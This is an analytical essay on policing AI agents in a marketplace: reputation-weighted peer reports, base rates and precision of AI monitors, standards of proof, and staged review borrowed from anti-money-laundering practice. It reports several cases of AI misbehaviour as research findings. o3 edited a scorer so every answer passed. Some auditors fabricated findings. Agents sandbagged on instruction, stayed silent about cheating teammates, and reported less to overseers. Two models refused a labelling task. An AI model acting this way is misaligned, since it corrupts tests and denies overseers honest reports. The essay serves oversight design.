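Ye and Steinhardt set α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent starts as if it had filed two valid reports and one false one, with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. The verifier checks the target only when that score reaches 2/3. Afterwards the score returns to zero, and each agent that contributed to it gains or loses reputation. One report from a new agent is just enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a lower reputation has to report the target again or needs other agents to report it too.

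A dishonest agent can exploit RepVote by mixing in enough accurate reports to stay credible, which Ye and Steinhardt call *reputation laundering*. One remedy is asymmetric weighting, which counts each false report k times. EscRepVote goes further and makes each false report cost more than the last, so the first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

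Suppose a rival of the shop has filed four valid reports and four false ones, and k is 3. The numerator is 2 + 4 = 6 under every rule, and only the penalty in the denominator changes.

| Rule | Penalty for four false reports | Reputation | Reports needed to trigger a check alone | Total valid reports needed to get back to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 4 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 2 | 8 |
| Asymmetric weights | 12 | 6/19 = 0.32 | 3 | 24 |
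| EscRepVote | 30 | 6/37 = 0.16 | 5 | 60 |

An agent can report the same target only once per round, so under EscRepVote this rival, acting alone, would need five rounds to get the shop checked.

The difference grows with the number of reports. Suppose an agent files 300 reports and keeps its reputation at 2/3 or above throughout. Up to 100 of those reports can be false under RepVote, 42 under asymmetric weights, and only 9 under EscRepVote. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, an agent's reputation falls towards zero if it keeps filing a fixed share of false reports, however small that share is.

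Honest agents that make mistakes also lose reputation. If 2% of an agent's reports are wrong, its reputation under EscRepVote is 0.61 after 1,000 reports and 0.24 after 5,000. The verifier's errors also lower an agent's reputation, since a valid report that it rejects counts as false. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter much, but a marketplace that runs for years would have to stop counting old mistakes.

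### How the mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by tracking the shares of violators and of compliant agents it had removed over successive rounds. They plotted one share against the other and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range. A score of 1 therefore means the mechanism did no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

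| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hinted at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
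| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hinted at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hinted at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
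| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings and EscRepVote in four, but Backfire's scores ranged from 0.72 to 6.83. Backfire does well when bad agents file false reports constantly, because each rejected report removes one of them. When abuse is rarer, the honest mistakes of good agents matter more. With fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than removing agents at random. EscRepVote is the safer choice because a marketplace operator usually doesn't know what kind of dishonest agents are present.

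EscRepVote used less of the verifier's computation in eight settings than Checked, which checks every report, but in the worst case it used 71% more.

Small differences in the table mean little. Ye and Steinhardt also tested EscRepVote with different values of k, using four seeds instead of eight. At k = 3, the same value as in the main results, it scored 3.40 against the fine-tuned advertisers instead of 2.76. That gap is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in the same setting.

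The score also depends on how many agents a mechanism eventually removes. A mechanism that removes every compliant agent can score at most 2, while one that removes only 10% of them can in principle reach 20. A mechanism can therefore score high even if it leaves many violators in place.

### Doubts about the simulations

The ground truth came from a language model, gpt-5-mini, so Ye and Steinhardt had a stronger model, gpt-5.4, judge the same agents. The two models agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment, and gpt-5-mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that gpt-5.4 found. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that their figures for rule-breaking are conservative.

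This error has the opposite effect on false reports. It inflates their count, because a correct report against a violator that gpt-5-mini missed is counted as false. In fishing, the stronger model found violations by 81 of the 218 agents that gpt-5-mini had cleared. In social media, it found violations by only 83 of 621, so the evidence of abuse there is more reliable. However, both judges are OpenAI models and may share some mistakes.

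The division into good and bad agents is also cruder than in a real market. An agent that clearly broke one rule in one round was scored as a violator, just like one that lied in every post. Half of each population was bad by design, whereas most sellers in a marketplace may be honest. Removal was the only penalty, although a marketplace could start with a milder one.

No new agents joined during a run, which probably makes the reputation systems look more effective than they are. On Moltbook, a security researcher used a single agent to register a huge number of accounts. If a dishonest operator can do the same in the marketplace, it can file each false report from a new account, which starts with a reputation of 2/3. The marketplace could attach reputation to the verified operator instead, so that all of a shop's agents share one record. It could also give newcomers a lower starting reputation,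 but then a new seller's honest report might go unread.

Ye and Steinhardt's simulations don't show whether a reputation system deters false reports. Agents could see who had been banned, but they never learned their own reputation or whether the verifier had rejected their reports. The reputation system, EscRepVote, therefore worked mainly by giving less weight to unreliable agents. Outside a simulation, the agents' operators would learn how the system works, and some would try to game it. For instance, the verifier reads the reason given for a report, so a reporter could write a reason that misleads it. The simulations didn't test direct attacks on the verifier.

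### Honest agents that stay silent

A reporting system also fails if honest agents don't use it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents in teams and gave them programming tasks they couldn't complete honestly. In 140 of the teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated. Only about 30% of the 420 other agents mentioned this in their final report to the user.

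The reporting rate depended heavily on the model. The two Claude models reported the cheating in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other five models in 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor was reading the chat did not reliably change the rate. Some agents did not report the cheating because they never opened the message (88 agents, including all 60 that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol). Nobody had asked the agents to report teammates, so a marketplace that asks them to may get more reports.

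Training can also make agents less willing to report. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that shared one reward. The agents almost always refused harmful actions throughout training, but they came to report less to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting fell because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though they didn't test this.

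If the shop runs several agents that share a goal, the marketplace shouldn't count on them to report one another. Most reports will come from rivals, which have the strongest reason to lie. If honest agents also vary as much as Ozer and colleagues found, the number of reports against a seller may depend more on which models its neighbours use than on what the seller did.

### Complaints and votes on Moltbook

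Several studies of Moltbook's first weeks examined whether its agents hold one another to any norms, and their findings seem to conflict. Manik and Wang (2026) found in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* that they do. They searched 39,026 posts for wording that gives instructions, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found it in 18.4%. They then searched 5,712 comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "against rules". Replies to posts with instructions were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts.

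This is weak evidence of enforcement, because a post can contain "run" without breaking any rule, and a keyword search can't show whether a comment containing "risky" objects to the post. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (Manik, 2026), found that corrective replies became more likely as posts became more directive. But its archive had the same numbers of posts, comments and agents as the original study's, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

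*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of bad behaviour. In February, agents flooded the site with automated posts for trading a token called mbc-20, publishing 356,389 on 9 February alone. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. They classified 305 of these as complaints, including 217 direct objections. Some complaints came from communities that the spam had never reached.

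In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted votes on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and that the comments had only 1,084 downvotes in total. The ten authors who posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there was "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms".

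These results are compatible, because a site where almost nobody votes against anything can still contain a few hundred written complaints. Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked for written disagreement and found almost none, but they compared comments with the messages those comments answered. That method would miss the complaints Feng and colleagues counted, which agents had published as separate posts. The conclusion that there was no evidence of enforcement is therefore too strong if enforcement includes written objections. But complaining about spam in a separate post does nothing to the spammer, and 305 complaints are few compared with roughly 600,000 token posts across the site.

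Objections also seldom got an answer. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with five matched communities on Reddit, where people post. When someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. The researchers detected challenges by searching for phrases such as "that's wrong". This method identified real challenges less reliably on Moltbook, so the true gap is probably smaller.

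The few Moltbook authors who returned after being challenged often made a real correction, so the agents were evidently able to correct themselves. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 responded with signs of a correction about 41% of the time when it could see the challenge and 8% when it couldn't. This suggests that much of the problem is what the site shows its agents.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also point to the agents' instructions. Every 30 minutes, agents fetched a checklist from the site and carried it out. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for voting or for reading replies to their own posts, although a separate file recommended upvoting good posts and correcting wrong ones. Adding a voting step raised the share of comments with upvotes only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days of data that followed. Hard limits changed behaviour far more. When the site capped what new agents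 could do on their first day, their average activity fell from 33 actions to 4.

The marketplace is therefore unlikely to get many honest reports by publishing a guideline that asks for them. Ye and Steinhardt suggest compulsory review, in which an agent can stay on the platform only if it sometimes judges another agent chosen at random. The marketplace could require a review before a seller posts a new listing. Random assignment would make it hard for a seller to target a particular rival, but a seller with nothing to gain from careful reading might approve everything. Ye and Steinhardt also suggest small bonuses for reports that prove accurate, much as competition authorities reward informers who leave a cartel. But an operator with two accounts could use one to break a rule and the other to report it and collect the bonus.

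## False alarms and the standard of proof

Peer reports and transcripts give the enforcer reasons to suspect a seller, but how likely a suspicion is to be correct depends largely on the base rate of violations. Suppose the marketplace uses a language model to monitor 1,000,000 selling sessions each day for misleading claims. The seller's agent breaks the rule in 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The monitor flags 80% of the sessions that break the rule and 5% of those that don't.

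The monitor flags 800 of the 1,000 violations and 49,950 (5%) of the 999,000 innocent sessions. Only 800 of its 50,750 flags are correct, a precision of 1.6%.

Catching more violations would barely improve precision, which would still be only 2% if the monitor caught all 1,000. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could flag only 800 innocent sessions, a false positive rate of about 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

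The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of guilt after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate) = 1/999 × 0.80/0.05 = 16/999

A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 16, so it is fairly strong evidence. The odds were just very low to begin with.

These assumptions are not too pessimistic about the monitor. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an AI auditor with a true positive rate of 81.5% and a false positive rate of 11.8%, which would give a precision of 0.7% in the marketplace. Gosmar and Dahl's best detector would also have a precision of about 0.7% there, down from 88% in their test.

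Some narrow tasks allow much lower false positive rates. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested whether detectors of AI-written text could stay under a cap on false accusations, and found false positive rates close to zero. But whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a question of fact, while reasonable judges disagree in more than one case in 1,250 about whether something is misleading.

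Training can also raise the false positive rate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang needed to include innocent models in the training to keep false positives low. A marketplace that trained its monitor only on dishonest sellers would probably have the same problem.

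The base rate is hard to know. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) measured how often programming agents told users their work was more complete or better tested than it was, which is close to a misleading product claim. A language model applied the same criteria to two collections of real sessions. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The marketplace's monitor would have a precision of about 23% at the higher rate and 1.6% at the lower one. The lower rate is also based on only a handful of severe cases, so a few wrong verdicts could account for all of them.

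### A separate standard for each penalty

Whether a precision of 1.6% is too low depends on what the enforcer does with a flag. Let p be the probability that the seller broke the rule, C_FP the cost of a wrongful penalty, and C_FN the cost of a missed violation. If the enforcer penalises the seller, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Penalising is the cheaper choice when

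(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The standard of proof is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed violation. Suppose a missed violation costs buyers $500, and a wrongful suspension costs an honest shop $2,000 in lost sales. The enforcer should then suspend a shop only if it is at least 2,000/2,500 = 80% sure of a violation. A wrongful warning might take only $10 worth of the owner's time, so the enforcer needs to be only 10/510, or about 2%, sure to issue one.

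The marketplace needs different standards of proof for warnings and suspensions. If it required an 80% probability of a violation before sending a warning, it would ignore many violations that a warning might have stopped. If it suspended sellers at a 2% probability, it could shut down 49 honest shops for each dishonest one.

A single flag from the monitor doesn't meet even the lower standard. Warning every flagged seller would cost honest shops $499,500 (49,950 × $10) and prevent at most $400,000 of harm (800 × $500). Suspending every flagged seller would cost honest shops almost $100 million.

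The formula also works in reverse, to check standards that someone has set by intuition. In the laptop battery case, the marketplace required 95% for a suspension and 70% for an order to reword a listing. If a missed violation costs $500, those standards imply that a wrongful suspension costs $9,500 and a wrongful order to reword costs $1,167. The first figure is plausible for a busy shop, but the second is far too high for an edit that takes an agent a few seconds, so the marketplace should probably lower the 70% standard.

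So far the calculation has assumed that a warning prevents as much harm as a suspension, which is unlikely. If a warning prevents only $100 of the $500, its standard rises to 10/110, or 9%. The suspension then has to be better than a warning as well as doing nothing. It prevents $400 more harm than a warning if the seller is guilty and costs $1,990 more if the seller is innocent, so its standard rises from 80% to 1,990/2,390, or 83%.

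The enforcer also needs p to be a real probability. When a language model returns a score of 0.8, it may be right far less than 80% of the time, especially if its developer tuned it on data in which half the cases were violations. The marketplace can check by taking past sessions that scored about 0.8 and calculating what share of them human reviewers confirmed as violations. It would have to repeat the check whenever the mix of sellers changed, since the base rate would change too.

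### Wrongful penalties as more than a cost

The formula lets a gain to buyers make up for a loss to an innocent shop. Many people think this is the wrong way to reason about punishment, because punishing someone for something they didn't do wrongs them, however much others benefit. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The formula can use this ratio. If a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the standard of proof is 10/11, or about 91%.

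But a bigger number doesn't fully answer the objection, because the standard still falls as the stakes rise. If some counterfeit batteries catch fire, for example, and a missed violation costs $200,000 on average, the standard for a $2,000 suspension drops to about 1%. The enforcer may then suspend roughly a hundred honest shops to stop one dishonest one. Anyone who thinks innocent people have a right not to be punished will reject this.

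An absolute ban on wrongful penalties would go too far the other way, because every enforcer makes mistakes and the marketplace could comply only by never penalising anyone. It would be more workable to treat penalties and precautions differently. The marketplace could set a minimum standard of proof, say 90%, for anything that goes on a seller's record or takes its money, whatever the stakes. It could still use the formula for precautions, such as hiding the batteries for two days while somebody tests them. If the batteries turned out to be genuine, the marketplace would pay the shop for its lost sales. It would then bear the cost of the low standard it chose, and have a reason to make fewer mistakes.

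This works only if the precaution's effects are temporary. Two days without listings might ruin a small shop in December, and a payment in January wouldn't bring it back.

The formula also doesn't account for the kind of evidence behind p. Suppose 85% of the accounts that signed up through one agency have turned out to be fraudulent. That is above 80%, so the formula allows the enforcer to suspend all the rest, including a shop whose listings it has never read. Legal philosophers call this *naked statistical evidence*, and courts are generally reluctant to hold someone liable on it alone. A practical reason to share that reluctance is that a shop gains nothing from honest listings if the enforcer will suspend it regardless of what they contain.

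The marketplace has to use some statistics about groups, since the base rate is itself a group statistic. But it can use them to choose which sessions to examine, and require some evidence about the session itself before it applies a penalty.

### What a second monitor adds

The obvious remedy for false alarms is to have a second monitor check the flagged sessions. This helps less if the two monitors make the same mistakes. They are *independent* if, once we know whether a session contains a violation, one monitor's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. If a second, independent monitor of equal accuracy also flags a session, the odds of guilt rise by another factor of 16, to 256/999, or a probability of about 20%.

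| What counts as a flag | Violations flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Two independent monitors agree | 640 | 2,498 | 20.4% |
| Three independent monitors agree | 512 | 125 | 80.4% |
| Two agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 640 | 24,975 | 2.5% |
| Two agree, but the second repeats all of the first one's verdicts | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
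| Either of two independent monitors | 960 | 97,403 | 1.0% |

With two independent monitors in agreement, the marketplace can justify a warning. With three, it just passes the 80% standard for a suspension, though it now misses almost half of the violations. If a person takes five minutes to check a flag, the second monitor also cuts the daily work from about 530 full-time reviewers to 33. (Banks face similarly large volumes of alerts about possible money laundering.)

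Most of this gain disappears if the monitors share even some of their errors. In the fourth row of the table, the second monitor is as accurate overall as an independent one, but precision reaches only 2.5%. Two copies of one model with the same instructions will produce results close to the fifth row, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A marketplace that multiplied the odds of guilt by 16 for each monitor, without checking whether their errors were independent, could suspend thousands of honest sellers while believing that each suspension was 80% likely to be correct.

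The marketplace can measure the overlap directly by running the second monitor on a few hundred sessions that the first monitor wrongly flagged. An independent monitor would flag about 5% of them. If the second monitor flags half, the marketplace should use the figures in the fourth row.

Monitors are more likely to differ if they look at different evidence. One might read the conversation while the other compares the seller's claims with the manufacturer's data sheet and never sees the seller's arguments. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response. The lowest uses *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the next uses a model to review what the agent did. Another approach is to give the second monitor a different job. Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol write the strongest case that a flagged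 agent had done nothing wrong, then decide whether to overturn the verdict of the first model, Claude Opus 5.

A monitor that checks only what an earlier one flagged can't catch a violation that the earlier one missed. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, an untuned trigger that selected which actions the AI auditor would examine cut the auditor's token use by 29%. It also cut the true positive rate from 81.5% to 37%, without improving the false positive rate.

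If missing a violation would be disastrous, the marketplace can instead act when either monitor flags a session. This catches 960 of the 1,000 violations but almost doubles the number of false alarms. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had people audit AI safety research for sabotage. Pooling several auditors' reports uncovered more of the sabotage, but the researchers calculated that only about 1.6% of individual auditors' flags would be right if 1% of projects were sabotaged.

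### AI auditors and METR's labelled transcripts

Estimating any of these rates requires transcripts with known answers. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. The two main kinds of misconduct it covers are *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scorer in an unintended way, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing worse than one can.

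METR found the reward hacking in existing runs by looking for suspicious scores and searching for words such as "cheating". People reviewed every case. METR found no natural sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the agent's reasoning. People confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were innocent. METR presumed another 8,229 innocent without human review, and estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong.

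*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) repeated METR's tests on MALT. Hall and Thompson used two models that METR had tried, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Because MALT contains only test tasks, they added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for users outside the laboratory.

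At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a program that solves programming-contest problems. o3 noticed that it shared a software library with the scorer and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass.

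The sandbagging result is weaker evidence, because an agent instructed to sabotage may do so more obviously than one with its own reasons. METR also found that monitors needed the agents' reasoning text to detect sandbagging well, but that the text made little difference for reward hacking, which is visible in the agent's code. A misleading claim is visible in what the agent tells the buyer, so in this respect the marketplace's task is more like detecting reward hacking.

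Even a true positive rate of 98% does not solve the base-rate problem. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with a 98% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts contained misconduct. At the marketplace's misconduct rate of 0.1%, it would produce about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

MALT is also too small to show that an auditor's false positive rate is low enough for the marketplace. If an auditor flagged none of the 1,014 confirmed innocent transcripts, that would show with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate was below about 0.3%. To show that the rate was below 0.08%, the marketplace would need about 3,750 confirmed innocent sessions with no false flags. The 8,229 unreviewed transcripts can't make up the difference, because their labels are wrong much more often than an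 auditor with a 0.08% false positive rate would flag an innocent session.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but appear extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. This makes sense because an estimate of prevalence doesn't require the auditor to be right about any particular agent. The marketplace only has to correct the share of flagged sessions for the known error rates:

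base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the marketplace, the monitor flags 5.075% of sessions, so the formula gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.1%, the correct base rate. But when violations are this rare, the estimate is accurate only if the false positive rate is known almost exactly. Using 4.9% for that rate instead of the true 5% gives an estimate of 0.23%, more than twice the true base rate. If 10% of sessions contained violations, the same error would change the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

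Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best for common misconduct, such as the milder exaggerations that Transluce found in 33% of the public sessions. For rare violations, people would still have to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged sessions. METR warns that the prevalence in its collection can't replace such a sample, because METR went looking for misconduct.

### Costs peculiar to agents

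The $2,000 cost of a wrongful suspension included only the shop's lost sales. When the seller is an AI agent, a wrongful suspension causes at least three other harms, all of which raise the standard of proof.

Other agents may depend on the suspended one. Suppose thirty resellers' agents check the shop's stock before they promise a delivery date, and each reseller loses $100 because the suspended agent doesn't answer. These losses add $3,000 to the cost of the wrongful suspension, bringing it to $5,000, and the standard of proof rises from 80% to 91%. The enforcer can lower this cost by choosing a narrower penalty. If it blocks new listings but lets the shop's agent answer stock queries and complete existing orders, the resellers lose nothing. To choose such a penalty, the enforcer has to know which agents rely on the one it is penalizing.

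An automated enforcer can also repeat a mistake quickly. A human moderator who misunderstands "refurbished" might wrongly penalise ten sellers before one of them complains. An enforcer with the same misunderstanding could suspend 4,000 sellers in ten minutes, at a cost of $8 million, before anybody reads the first complaint. Buyers would also lose more than usual, because they couldn't switch to another seller of refurbished goods. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each case separately, while these 4,000 suspensions all come from one mistake. The marketplace could limit the enforcer to, say, 50 suspensions for the same reason before a person has to approve more. The same mistake would then cost $100,000. A real wave of fraud would also hit the limit, so someone would have to be on call to lift it.

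Speed also means that the monitor checks each honest agent often. The million sessions come from 20,000 agents, or 50 each per day. At a false positive rate of 5%, an honest agent gets an average of 2.5 false flags a day. Even at 0.08% it gets one every 25 days, so a rule that removed agents after three flags would remove a typical honest agent in about two and a half months, and sooner if it had more sessions. The enforcer should consider the share of an agent's sessions that are flagged, not the number.

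Finally, operators may respond to wrongful penalties by making their agents overcautious. After one mistaken suspension, the shop's owner might instruct the agent never to say whether a battery suits a particular laptop. A human salesperson would probably still answer an easy question, but every copy of the agent may follow the new instruction from then on. Buyers then lose true and useful answers. If this costs them ten cents in each of the 999,000 honest sessions, the daily loss is about $100,000, a fifth of the harm from all 1,000 violations.

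This harm is easy to overlook because it produces no complaints or appeals, and the monitor's figures may even improve as agents say less. The marketplace could look for it by asking agents the same set of ordinary questions each month and counting how many they decline to answer. If refusals rise after the enforcer becomes stricter, violations have fallen partly because agents are withholding honest answers.

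## Staged review in financial surveillance

Banks have worked with imprecise monitors for decades. They look for *money laundering* (disguising where criminal money came from) among a huge number of honest payments, so they review suspicions in stages. A quick automated check covers every payment, and each later stage spends more time on fewer cases.

Suppose thirty new customers pay the electronics shop a total of $40,000 on Monday, and on Tuesday the shop sends $38,000 to a foreign supplier it has never paid. The bank's software has a rule about money that arrives from many accounts and leaves quickly, so it raises an alert. An analyst spends a few minutes comparing the payment with the shop's history. Most alerts are closed at this stage, but the shop has never had a week like this, so the analyst opens a case. An investigator then reads the account-opening documents, looks up the supplier,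 and may ask the shop for an invoice. If the payment still looks suspicious, the bank files a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The report goes into a database that police, tax investigators and other officials can search.

### How many alerts survive each stage

The best public count comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, it surveyed 19 of its members about their work in 2017.

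| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 16 million | – |
| SARs filed | 640,000 | 4% |
| SARs that led to a follow-up inquiry | about 26,000 | 4% |

The last row is rough because it applies the median bank's follow-up rate to all 19 banks. On these figures, about one alert in 600 led an official to contact the bank. The survey's headline figures leave out the case stage, which probably accounts for much of the work. In a later survey by the same lobby group, described by Consumer Finance Monitor, banks put the average time to complete a SAR at 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At that rate, 640,000 reports would take about 7,600 people a year to complete.

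Officials can read a report in the database without contacting the bank, so the number of follow-up inquiries understates how much they use the reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs and 63.9 million searches of its data. The tax authority's criminal branch opened only 11.7% of that year's investigations on the basis of a bank's filing, but in 88.6% of its investigations the main subject already had at least one filing. Investigators therefore seem to use the database more to look up information for existing cases than to find new ones.

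The usefulness of the reports is harder to measure. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that over 72% of staff at six federal agencies had used bank filings in investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to FinCEN's claim of more than 90% "effectiveness" because the figure only shows that surveyed users value the data. These users are officials who get the data for free, so they have little reason to call it useless.

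### The claim that over 90% of alerts are false

People in the industry often say that more than 90% of anti-money-laundering alerts are false. The figure is as high as 95% for many banks, according to *Project Hertha*, a report by the BIS Innovation Hub, the technology arm of an international organisation of central banks. The report cites a 2024 article by Oztas and colleagues, but that article is weak support for a precise percentage because its title describes it as a qualitative analysis with points of view from industry.

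The Bank Policy Institute's survey is better support because it rests on counts. If 4% of alerts lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR), the other 96% produce no separate report, but they aren't necessarily all false. The analyst may have missed a crime, or the bank may have combined several alerts about one customer into a single report. A SAR doesn't prove guilt either, so the share of alerts that were false could be higher or lower than 96%.

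The 95% figure is the share of flagged payments that are honest, so precision would be about 5%. The industry also calls this figure a "false positive rate", but that term normally means the share of honest payments that are flagged, and banks don't flag 95% of those.

### Why banks report too much

A US bank can be fined heavily for failing to report money laundering, but it isn't fined for reporting an honest customer, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that penalties for accidental omissions create strong incentives to over-report. One category of suspicious activity report (SAR) covers payments with no apparent lawful purpose, so a bank that can't explain a payment has to report it. Court speaks for the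 banks that pay the fines, but the difference in penalties makes the incentive easy to see.

The economist Előd Takáts modelled it in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a payment, which gives it a high or low signal of laundering. It then decides whether to report. The authority investigates some payments with a report and some without, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report. The report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the authority learns only whether the bank chose to file one. Let q be the probability that a payment is laundering given the bank's signal, I the probability that the authority would uncover it without a report, F the fine, and c the cost of filing. The bank reports when

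q × I × F > c

Suppose 10% of the payments are laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. A payment with a high signal then has a 31% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal 2.7%. If a report costs $100, monitoring costs $10 per payment, and the authority uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the model's formulas give these results:

| Fine | What the bank does | Chance that a reported payment is laundering |
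|---|---|---|
| Below $9,000 | Neither monitors nor reports | – |
| $9,000 to $74,000 | Reports payments with a high signal | 31% |
| Above $74,000 | Reports every payment | 10% |

When the fine exceeds $74,000, a bank benefits from reporting even a payment with a 2.7% chance of being laundering. The reports then contain no information, because 10% of reported payments are laundering, the same share as among all payments. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". As fines rise, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they would be if banks reported nothing.

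Takáts suggests lower fines, or a period in which banks with good reporting records can't be fined at all. The authority could also charge a fee for each report, so that a bank pays something for diluting the other reports. It could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks don't pay more on average.

The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The authority investigates more when the harm is greater, which makes any given fine more threatening. If the authority uncovered 8% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached about $46,000.

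Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cuts the cost of a report to $1 while monitoring still costs $10, the bank won't monitor at all when the fine is below $2,200, and above that it will monitor and report everything. Only a fee, not a fine of any size, can then get the bank to report selectively. Court wants fewer low-value reports, but also wants simpler forms and automated filing, which would undermine that goal unless fines fall too.

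The evidence for crying wolf is suggestive. Takáts notes that US fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and banks filed more and more reports, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may also have changed their priorities, especially after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This fits the model if these banks were still in the range where more pressure improves reporting, but it counts against the idea that pressure always produces low-quality reports.

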